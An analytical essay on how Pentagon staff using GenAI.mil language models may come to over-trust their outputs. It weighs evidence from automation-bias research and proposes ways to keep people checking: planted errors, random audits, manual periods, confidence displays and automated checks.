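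Officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. In June, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, another official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site, and about half a million of them used it pretty much every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Graham (2026) reported a larger number that same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had given it three weeks earlier in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

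The half million daily users matter most here, because they are the ones building up a long record with the models.

Much of their work is ordinary office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that takes five hours to draft instead of 200. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for the military version of ChatGPT. Michael said in June that he was talking about the average employee, not people fighting in Central Command. But Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a task force is also fitting GenAI.mil into the work of the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Mazol said the department would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

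### How much training users get

The department offers free training. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list, which makes about one person in training for every 30 users he claimed. (Others may have learned from recorded courses or from colleagues.)

Public descriptions of the training are mostly about using the models. The launch announcement from the Defense Department (which has also called itself the War Department since 2025) describes sessions designed to "build confidence in using AI". A workshop at an Air Force base in Oklahoma covered writing prompts, AI agents and model behavior, according to AFLCMC's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. These descriptions are short, and the training may also teach checking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, explicitly ordered the whole workforce to use the models, writing that "AI should be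 in your battle rhythm every single day".

Most users have therefore probably not had a course like the officer's, and some may have checked very little from the first week.

Nobody can tell from public information how much these users ought to check, either. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or quality assessments. When asked about risk, Michael said that guardrails were in place and compared them to the rules for using a web browser. Such rules can stop people from using a model for forbidden purposes, but they will not catch a wrong load limit. According to the launch announcement, connecting Gemini to Google Search would greatly reduce invented statements. Search may help with public facts, but it cannot help with the engineers' report on the bridge, which is not on the web.

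### Does a staff have the conditions for complacency?

In the laboratory, people missed a machine's failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, as many do in staff work. Samuel Canter, who has been an action officer (a staff member who does the daily work of the bureaucracy) at the Pentagon and the White House, describes the job in *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) as making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating across offices. An officer who stops to check a source has less time for these tasks. Canter also warns that people may give in to automation bias under high stress. In a crisis, officers have more tasks competing for their attention, and errors are more dangerous.

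Checks also take far more work on a staff than they did in the experiments, because the officer may have to find a scanned survey in an archive or ask another office for it.

The time for checking might come from the hours that a model saves. Drafting Michael's report to Congress with a model takes five hours instead of 200. If the report contains 120 statements worth checking, at ten minutes each, checking them all takes 20 hours, and the staff still saves 175. But a commander who has heard that the report takes five hours may plan for only five, and then someone has to do the checking in the evening. The people who spent 200 hours on the report also read the source papers, so they knew enough to be surprised by a strange figure, while someone who spends five hours on it may not.

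Nobody has published a record of the models' performance, so it is harder to judge whether they are steady. But the officer's expectations depend on the record she sees, and if she counts undetected errors as correct results, even an uneven model will look steady to her. The models also change. If she switches from Gemini to Grok, she starts with no evidence about how well Grok reads engineering surveys, but she may trust it as much as she trusted Gemini without thinking about it, because the two sit side by side on the same website.

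Unlike the laboratory participants, a staff officer can go back to the sources, puts her name on the paper and may be under orders to check. These protections are good reasons not to apply detection rates from a flight simulation to a headquarters, but they help little when she never learns that a summary was wrong.

### Errors that surface and errors that may not

How soon a staff learns of an error depends largely on what the model was producing. The timings below are illustrative.

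| Product | How an error would come to light | When |
|---|---|---|
| Travel form | The finance office sends it back | Days |
| Supply request | The wrong parts arrive | Weeks |
| Load limit of a bridge | A vehicle damages the bridge | The day of the crossing, or never if the convoy takes another road |
| Annual report to Congress | A reader who knows the subject objects | Months, or never |
| Assessment of an adversary's intentions | Events seem to contradict it | Perhaps never |

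Users can learn how much checking the model needs on travel forms by using it for them. The feedback is quick, it comes whether or not anyone checked, and an error does little damage. A user who stops checking them after a few hundred correct ones may well be showing calibrated reliance.

Assessments of an adversary are at the other extreme, because later events often don't show whether they were right. Suppose the model condenses 30 intelligence reports into the judgment that the opposing force will probably withdraw from the river within a week. If the force stays, that doesn't prove the judgment wrong, because withdrawal was only probable. If the force withdraws because it has run out of fuel, but the reason given in the summary was low morale, the staff will most likely still count the summary as a success. Or suppose the summary includes a warning of an attack, the commander reinforces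 the crossing, and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy, and it could be decades before anyone reads the enemy's files and finds out.

The officer can still check whether the summary represents the reports accurately and whether it omits one that supports the opposite conclusion. But she has no document that shows whether the judgment itself is right. The assessment could therefore be bad even if she scored highly for opening sources and read every one carefully.

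Experience with one kind of product may also affect how staff treat another, as the results of Foroughi and colleagues suggest. An officer who uses the same chat window for everything will get nearly all her feedback on forms, requests and schedules. She may be right to trust the model on those, but if she extends that trust to assessments, she is relying on a record with hardly any evidence about them.

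Canter's advice on what to automate makes this more pressing. He argues that bureaucratic processes, including automated ones, work best where the workflow is predictable and rich in data, while many strategic assignments are ambiguous and need abstract reasoning. The advice is sensible, but errors also tend to surface in predictable work, so a staff that starts there will have seen months of success before it gives the model its first ambiguous assignment.

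### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Even if the Pentagon published a single error rate for GenAI.mil, a staff could easily misuse it. Suppose a staff gets 2,000 items from a model in ten weeks and ten are wrong, so the model is 99.5 percent reliable overall. If nine of those errors are among 100 items taken from scanned engineering surveys, the model is only 91 percent reliable on those items.

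| Items | Number | Errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scanned surveys | 100 | 9 | 91 percent |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 1 | 99.95 percent |
| All items | 2,000 | 10 | 99.5 percent |

Under the cost model for the officer's colleague, an item is worth checking if its chance of a serious error is above about 2.1 percent. Someone who knows only the overall rate of 0.5 percent will apply it to every item and check nothing. That is the right decision for 1,900 of the items but badly wrong for the other 100.

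Checking a random sample is not much better. A hundred checks take about 17 hours. If he spreads them over all 2,000 items, he can expect to catch 0.4 errors, since he spots four of every five errors in the items he checks. He can expect to catch about seven if he spends those hours on the surveys instead.

He does not need a precise figure for each task to do this. Nine errors in 100 surveys are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 16 percent, and checking is worthwhile across that whole range. But someone must have checked enough surveys to notice the errors and kept records by task. The line between reliable and unreliable work may also be less obvious than the one between supply returns and surveys. A model might do well on clean scans and badly on tables that run over two pages, or well on American units and badly on foreign ones with similar names.

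### Evidence from simulated engagements

No published study seems to have measured how much a military staff checks a language model's output over months of use. The nearest military evidence concerns weapons and covers minutes or days.

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment in which 18 people made simulated decisions about which enemy targets to engage, sometimes with an automated aid. Some versions of the aid only organised information, while others recommended what to do. Participants chose correctly 89 percent of the time without an aid, but only 70 percent of the time when the aid gave wrong advice.

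The share of bad decisions therefore rose from 11 percent without the aid to 30 percent when the aid was wrong. An aid that does this much harm when it is wrong can still improve average accuracy. If it is right four times in five, people using it will do better overall than people without it as long as they decide correctly in at least 94 percent of the cases where it is right. A commander who looks only at overall accuracy might see an improvement and miss that his staff has become worse at the cases where the machine fails.

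This is evidence of automation bias under time pressure, not of learned neglect, because the aid was wrong far too often to build up a long record of correct advice. But the decision is recognisably military, and it resembles a use that Michael described in June. He said that people still draw up target lists independently of AI, but that AI could work out the best time to strike a target someone else had selected. An officer who receives one recommended time is in the same position as the participants whose aid recommended a decision. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information instead, so that users can inspect the raw data.

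### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The official investigations do not support the simple explanation, often given by writers on automation, that the soldiers just trusted the machine too much.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) describes the better documented case, in which a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment sent the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, in line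 with their rules of engagement. The missile killed both men on board the Tornado.

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
- The rules of engagement did not do enough to stop crews from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
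- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had not focused on recognising false alarms.
- The battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes that mattered.
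- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, and its crew did not know.
- Those who planned the aircraft's route had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.
- The instructions on flying without working identification equipment were misleading.

Complacency is not among them. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition requires evidence that the crew monitored the system less than they should have, and the inquiry describes no required check that they skipped. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but the crew had been trained not to wait.

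The case also doesn't show a long run of correct results wearing down good habits, because the war was only a few days old. If the crew trusted the machine too much, it was because the Army had taught them to.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions about the system as a whole. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Less is public about the other aircraft, an American F/A-18, because the board's full report is classified.

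John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with decades of Patriot experience, comes closest to diagnosing complacency. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes operators who trusted the automation uncritically. Hawley traces this trust to the Army, which had automated Patriot's control functions without enough thought about what the operators would then do, and had trained crews more in routine drills than in judgment. His account fits the inquiries well.

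The Patriot figures also show how an overall rate can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots fired on two of them, so more than 99.99 percent were not fired on. But the board's summary mentions only 11 targets that Patriots fired at, nine enemy missiles and these two aircraft, which means 18 percent of those targets were friendly. The first rate describes a sortie picked at random from the whole war. A crew looking at a symbol for an incoming missile needs to know how often that symbol turns out to be a friendly aircraft, and on those numbers this was not rare.

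A staff officer has hours where the Patriot crew had a minute, and a wrong summary rarely kills anyone directly, so the more useful comparison is with how the Army trained its crews. If training builds confidence in a machine without practice at recognising its false outputs, staff can over-rely on it from the first day. A commander who later blames months of good results would then be wrong about the cause.

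### Review chains

Staff papers usually pass through several reviewers, who ought to catch what one tired officer misses. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors they see, 12.5 percent of the errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) remain.

If the second and third reviewers assume that the first has checked the sources, they may read only for style. In that case, all three sign the paper, but the chain still misses 50 percent of errors, the same share the first reviewer would miss alone.

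Experiments suggest people do ease off in this way. Juliane Domeinski and colleagues reported in 2007 that participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process cross-checked it significantly less than people who worked alone. Both crewmates together made no more checks than one person working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting in less effort when others share the job. In a later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the monitoring and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Two of them together did no better than one person alone. These results agree with Skitka's finding that pairs of students made about as many errors as individuals.

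The table shows what different habits would do to the chain of three, starting from reviewers who could each catch half of the errors.

| How the reviewers work | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| All three check independently | 12.5 percent |
| All three check independently, but each catches a quarter fewer errors | 24 percent |
| The second and third check one item in five and pass the rest | 40.5 percent |
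| The second and third rely on the first | 50 percent |
| All three check carefully, but for the same half of the errors | 50 percent |

In the last row, the reviewers all look for the same kind of error, and none of them loafs. Suppose half of the errors are wrong figures and half are omissions, such as a missing paragraph about the bridge. If every reviewer only compares the figures with the sources, the whole chain catches half of the errors, the same as one reviewer would. Three people with the same training may be especially likely to do this. An engineer, an intelligence analyst and a lawyer would probably overlook different things, so their checks would be closer to the independent case.

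Lopez suggests that having three models on GenAI.mil lets users get a first, second and third opinion. This could help if the models make different mistakes. But if a smudge on a scanned report makes 40 look like 60, all three may give 60. An officer who asks all three will then feel much surer of the number than if she had asked one, even though she still hasn't looked at the report.

The laboratory participants monitored a process side by side, while staff reviewers usually see a paper one after another, which could make complacency worse. A participant could only guess what a partner watching the same gauges was doing, but the third reviewer of a paper can see that two colleagues have already approved it. He will also come across fewer errors because they have removed some, so the model will look better to him than it is, and the remaining errors will be rarer and easier to miss. On the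 other hand, a military reviewer is accountable for what he signs in a way that a volunteer in a simulated chemical plant is not.

Sharing a review among several people may weaken each person's checking less if a missed error can be traced to the reviewer who missed it. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and two of them together did better than one. A staff that records only the final approval cannot give its reviewers such feedback. If someone later finds a wrong load limit in a paper, the record will show that everyone approved the paper, but not who compared it with the engineers' report.

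## Measures that keep people checking during use

Missed errors have several causes, so a measure that gets the officer to open the source may not get her to take in what it says, or help her find out afterwards that she missed something.

### Reminders

The simplest measure is to remind people to pay attention, as many partly automated cars do. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 drivers new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The cars monitored attention by detecting slight movements of the steering wheel. If the wheel stayed still for too long, the car showed a message and a flashing blue light, then began to beep. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

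The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of alerts that went beyond the silent first stage fell by 64 percent, but the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts in the first week and 43 percent in the fourth. They also looked away from the road more around the time of the reminders, and took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than before once an alert stopped. In 126 cases, they stopped the alert with a knee or another part of the body.

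IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes drivers who had learned what the car would accept. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if a car trains them to think that this counts as paying attention.

The study had no group that drove without reminders, and it examined behaviour only around the alerts, not over whole trips. It therefore cannot show that the reminders made anyone less attentive, and drivers might have been less attentive without them. Losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip may have been a stronger deterrent. Drivers lost it 16 times, but only once in the last week. Twelve of those cases involved one driver, so this is mostly evidence about that person.

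An officer can tick a box on a staff form that reads "I have checked the sources" without checking anything, so the box has the same weakness as the steering wheel. Skitka's students likewise ignored the word "Verify" on their aid's messages. A better prompt requires an answer that the officer can get only by checking. For the bridge, the form could require the load limit of the next bridge in the engineers' table, a figure that is not in the summary. To find it, the officer has to open the report and go to the right part of the table, where she has a good chance of seeing the 40.

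Someone has to write these questions, so they suit a few important products better than hundreds of routine ones. They also fail if the officer asks the language model for the answers.

### Accountability for accuracy

Accountability gives people a reason to do the whole check instead of the minimum a prompt requires. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with 181 people who worked with an automated aid. People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

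What people are held accountable for affects how much they check. If a commander asks why a paper is late but never where its figures came from, his officers are accountable for speed, which gives them a reason to check less.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

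Accountability may affect professionals less. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator and found no significant effect on that performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their flying. The same could be true of staff officers, who already sign their papers.

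Telling people that they are responsible also differs from asking them to account for a particular decision. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who were warned about possible system errors checked more than those given general instructions, but participants whose instructions stressed their responsibility for the decision did not. This fits Skitka's finding that explaining how people go wrong worked better than ordering them to verify.

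Holding officers accountable for missed errors is easy to announce, but it can backfire. Officers who expect punishment for every missed error have a reason to quietly correct the ones they find late, and their colleagues then learn less about how often the model fails. Accountability also doesn't help with errors that nobody discovers, so a commander who wants to know whether his officers are catching errors needs to test them with errors he already knows about.

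### Planted threats in airport baggage

One way to keep people checking is to seed errors for them to find. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now use a technology called threat image projection on a large scale. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. If she presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

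Planting known targets makes targets more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect. It also gives people feedback they almost never get from real threats and lets supervisors measure how much people miss.

The evidence for planted images is strongest for their use in measuring screeners' performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

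However, screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. A good score on planted images therefore overstates how many real threats a screener would catch, though it can still show which screeners are better.

The study does not establish that seeds keep people alert, because every screener saw them, so there was no comparison group. Screeners did catch a growing share of the planted images over the four years, but they may have become familiar with the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year.

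### Seeding a staff's work

Suppose a staff section reviews 660 outputs from a language model each month, and 1 percent of them contain a serious error. That is about seven errors. If someone plants an error in one output in 50, this adds about 13, and the share of outputs with an error rises to about 3 percent. (The airport's target for planted images was almost the same, at 2.9 percent of bags.)

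The reviewers catch eight of the 13 seeded errors in the first month, or 62 percent. Thirteen is too few to estimate their detection rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 82 percent.

The section could pool a year's results. If its reviewers catch 96 of 156 seeds, the interval narrows to about 54 to 69 percent. Twelve similar sections could collect as many seeds in one month, but their average might hide one very careless section.

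Pooling results over time also hides the decline that seeding is supposed to reveal. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent, the section needs about 80 seeds before the fall and 80 after it. At 13 seeds a month, each set takes six months to collect. Six sections that pooled their results could finish each set in about a month.

The number of seeds is far too small to judge individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and more when the images were too easy. For decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 80 percent, which took 214 images on average. If four reviewers share 13 seeds a month, each needs about two and a half years to reach 100 and more than five years to reach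 214. A commander who praises or disciplines them based on one month's results would mostly be responding to luck.

Seeds might improve detection modestly. If reviewers behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment on the prevalence effect, using seeds to raise the error rate from 1 to 3 percent might cut misses from 30 to about 23 percent, and the section would miss 1.5 real errors a month instead of two. This estimate assumes that reviewing documents resembles searching cluttered pictures. Seeds would help much more if they also stopped people from gradually giving up checking, but the airport data cannot show whether they do.

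Seeds can also make people check too much. The true error rate is 1 percent, below the colleague's threshold of about 2.1 percent. At that rate, a ten-minute check saves 4.8 minutes on average, so checking all 660 outputs would waste about 57 hours a month. But a reviewer who counts seeds as ordinary errors sees a rate of 3 percent and concludes that everything is worth checking. The section should therefore seed only the work it has already decided needs checking, and tell reviewers the error rate without the seeds.

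### Taking the seeds out again

An airport can show screeners a picture of a bomb without putting a bomb on the aircraft, but a wrong load limit planted in a summary is a real error. If the reviewers catch only eight of 13 planted errors, the other five will go to the commander unless something else stops them.

The section therefore needs a record of each seed before any reviewer sees it. Someone other than the reviewers should plant the seed, save the original output, and log the exact change, its place in the text and the product it belongs to. The seeded copy stays inside the review system, where nobody can forward it or quote it in another paper. When the reviewer finishes, the software shows her the seed, whether or not she found it, and she checks the original again for real errors. Her other corrections go into the original, and only that version leaves the section. Before release,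 the software compares it with the log and blocks it if any seed remains.

The process for removing missed seeds will sometimes fail. At five missed seeds a month, the section depends on it about 60 times a year. If removal fails once in 100 times, a planted false statement will reach a finished product about every 20 months. That may be acceptable for a supply schedule, but for the bridge, the section should use a practice copy that cannot enter the real file.

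Using a wholly fictitious product leaves no planted error to remove from real work. Some airports similarly show screeners stored images of whole bags that contain threats. Supervisors can check these images for realism beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. But this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag and notice that it doesn't match. A staff would face the same difficulty, since an officer who knows her area may notice that nobody has ever heard of a bridge the product describes. Each fictitious product also takes a full review that contributes nothing to the day's work.

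### Recognisable seeds

If people can tell planted errors from real ones, they may learn to look for the planted ones instead. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

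The problem mostly affected threats that the software placed among loose items in a tray. Screeners found 65 percent of those unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of threats inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that the technology still served its purpose because most images looked real, but they warned of a security risk if screeners began looking for signs of a fake instead of threats.

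Seeds in documents could be just as easy to recognize. The person who writes them may always change a number, never plant more than one error in a document, or choose absurd values such as 900 tonnes. Reviewers would learn to scan for odd numbers. They might soon catch 12 seeds out of 13 while catching no more real errors than before, and their commander would think the measure was working well.

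A section could make its seeded errors more realistic by reusing errors the model has made, preferably ones from another section, which its own reviewers won't remember. The seeded errors should also match the kinds of error that matter. Bahner and colleagues found that people who had met one kind of failure in training did not become more careful about another, so reviewers who see only changed figures may never start looking for missing paragraphs.

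Even when planted threats are realistic, screeners who never see any other kind may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. Buser and colleagues warn of this risk and therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real items.

### Random audits

Staff could use audits to find errors that nobody planted. A separate checker compares a random sample of finished products with their sources, without knowing what the reviewers found. Audits address censored feedback by revealing errors in outputs that nobody checked or that reviewers checked badly.

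Serious errors are so rare that a small audit seldom finds one. If the reviewers catch 62 percent of the seven or so real errors each month, about 2.5 still go out. An auditor who spends five and a half hours a month rechecking 33 of the 660 products, or 5 percent, finds an error about once every eight months, even if she misses nothing. Half a year of audits without an error is therefore hardly any evidence that the section is checking well.

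An audit can reveal poor checking much sooner if the auditor examines the checks as well as the errors. Suppose reviewers have to note the source page and line for each important figure. If half of the notes are missing or give the wrong page, the auditor will see this in the first month. She can also ask a reviewer to explain how he verified a particular statement, which makes him accountable for accuracy before a serious error occurs.

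The closest support comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where people who shared a task monitored better when they expected feedback on their own performance. The study used a different arrangement and lasted much less than a year. Audits will also fail if reviewers know which products the auditor will choose, or if the auditor also starts checking less carefully after months without finding anything. The auditor's own work could include a few deliberately planted errors.

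### Doing the work by hand

Another approach is to give the work back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the flight simulation from the 1993 experiment. People flew three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly had to. A control group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

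All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups included ten minutes of manual work. In one, everyone did it on a schedule, and in the other, only the people who were doing badly did it. Both groups detected significantly more failures afterward than before.

The manual period might have helped because people practised reading the gauges, because it broke up a long run of relying on the automation, or because they saw for themselves how often the engine malfunctioned. The experiment did not separate these explanations. It also ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show whether one manual day a month would help staff.

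*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, tested having software detect when people's attention is slipping and letting people choose when to take over. In one experiment, 40 students did several tasks at once, and for half of them, brain activity determined when they had to do a tracking task by hand. The others got the same pattern of switches regardless of their own brain activity, and the two groups performed about equally well. In another experiment, students who had to press a button to turn on the automation managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than students who got the same switches without having to choose them.

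These results do not show whether manual periods help, because everyone had them. They also concern a different task from the one where people were supposed to catch failures. But they give no reason to schedule manual periods with anything more elaborate than a calendar.

The officer could return to manual work by writing one summary a week from the original reports and then comparing it with the model's version. This keeps up her skill at finding and reading the sources. It also helps with omissions, which few other measures do, because after reading the reports herself she is likely to notice if the model's summary leaves out the bridge. The exercise takes time, and she may never do it if she saves it for a quiet week. She also loses most of the benefit if she reads the model's summary first.

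### Letting the machine show its doubts

The measures so far try to make people check more. Another option is to direct the checking they already do toward the outputs most likely to be wrong.

An overall reliability figure is the same for every output, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

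Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that information about individual cases can bring people closer to calibrated reliance, which months of experience with a single average cannot do.

Displaying the language model's confidence helps only if that confidence is justified. If the model reads a smudged 40 as 60 and displays high confidence, the officer has even less reason to open the report. Before showing confidence figures to anyone, a staff should compare them with a few hundred outputs that people have carefully checked. If outputs marked as 99 percent certain are wrong one time in ten, the display will do harm.

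### Automated checks

Software can also check outputs and send people only the doubtful ones. For example, a program could look up every cited figure and flag any that do not match the source. An officer then has fewer checks to fit around her other work, and a larger share of the outputs she sees contain errors.

Suppose a program flags 100 of the section's 660 outputs, and these contain five of the 6.6 errors expected each month. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will find four of the five.

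| Method | Outputs people check | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 660 | 110 | 5.3 |
| Check a random 100 | 100 | 17 | 0.8 |
| Check the 100 that the program flagged | 100 | 17 | 4 |

The program makes the same 17 hours five times as productive. But about 1.6 errors remain among the 560 outputs it passed, and people will probably stop checking those outputs.

In the experiment where Skitka's students underrated their aid, another 40 students worked without one, and comparing the two groups shows how strong this tendency can be. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 89, and the others to 84. An automated check can therefore improve the overall result and still make people worse at catching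 what it misses.

Software may still check better than people do. The testers of Claude Code refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so a program would not have to be very good to beat them. The results could improve further if people then read the few remaining requests carefully, although Anthropic's test did not measure this.

Automated checks work best when they fail for different reasons than the language model does. But a program that looks up cited figures will never flag a missing paragraph, so an auditor should take some of her random sample from the outputs that the program passed.

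### Where to spend the hours

Even with all these measures, a section will not have time to check everything. It should spend the most time where a minute of checking prevents the most loss. That depends on the stakes, the error rate, how easy the check is and how soon an error would show.

Finding an error early usually limits the damage. If the finance office returns a wrong travel form within three days, the error might waste 15 minutes. At an error rate of 1 percent, a ten-minute check that catches four errors in five saves an average of about seven seconds. If an error in a movement plan would waste 6,000 minutes before anyone noticed it, the same check saves an average of 48 minutes.

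A team that checks only where errors have already caused trouble would neglect work whose errors may never come to light. For that work, checking is almost the only way to learn how reliable the model is.

Suppose the section has about 40 hours a month. It might divide them like this, assuming that assessments take twice as long to check as other products:

| Product | Outputs | When an error would show | Outputs checked | Hours |
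|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel forms and schedules | 400 | Days | 20, at random | 3.3 |
| Supply requests | 140 | Weeks | 35, those with the highest stakes | 5.8 |
| Load limits and other movement data | 60 | During the movement, or never | All 60 | 10 |
| Assessments and papers for senior leaders | 60 | Months, or never | All 60 | 20 |
| Total | 660 | | 175 | 39 |

Checking the 20 travel forms is barely worth the effort for the individual errors it catches, but it can reveal a rise in the error rate. If a model update raised the error rate on forms from 1 to 10 percent, those 20 checks would have about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one error that month.

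Planted errors belong mainly among the 120 movement products and assessments, because the section has decided that people must check all of these. Planting all 13 there would put an error in one product in nine, and reviewers would soon notice the pattern. Planting errors in only one product in 50 would yield two or three a month, so the section would have to pool its results with those of many other sections.

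The section should change how it divides its checking hours when the evidence changes. If the audit finds that the model often misreads scanned supply records, the section should move those requests up to full checking. Some of the hours could come from assessments that only repeat last month's. When the section switches to a different model, it should check more of everything for the first few weeks.
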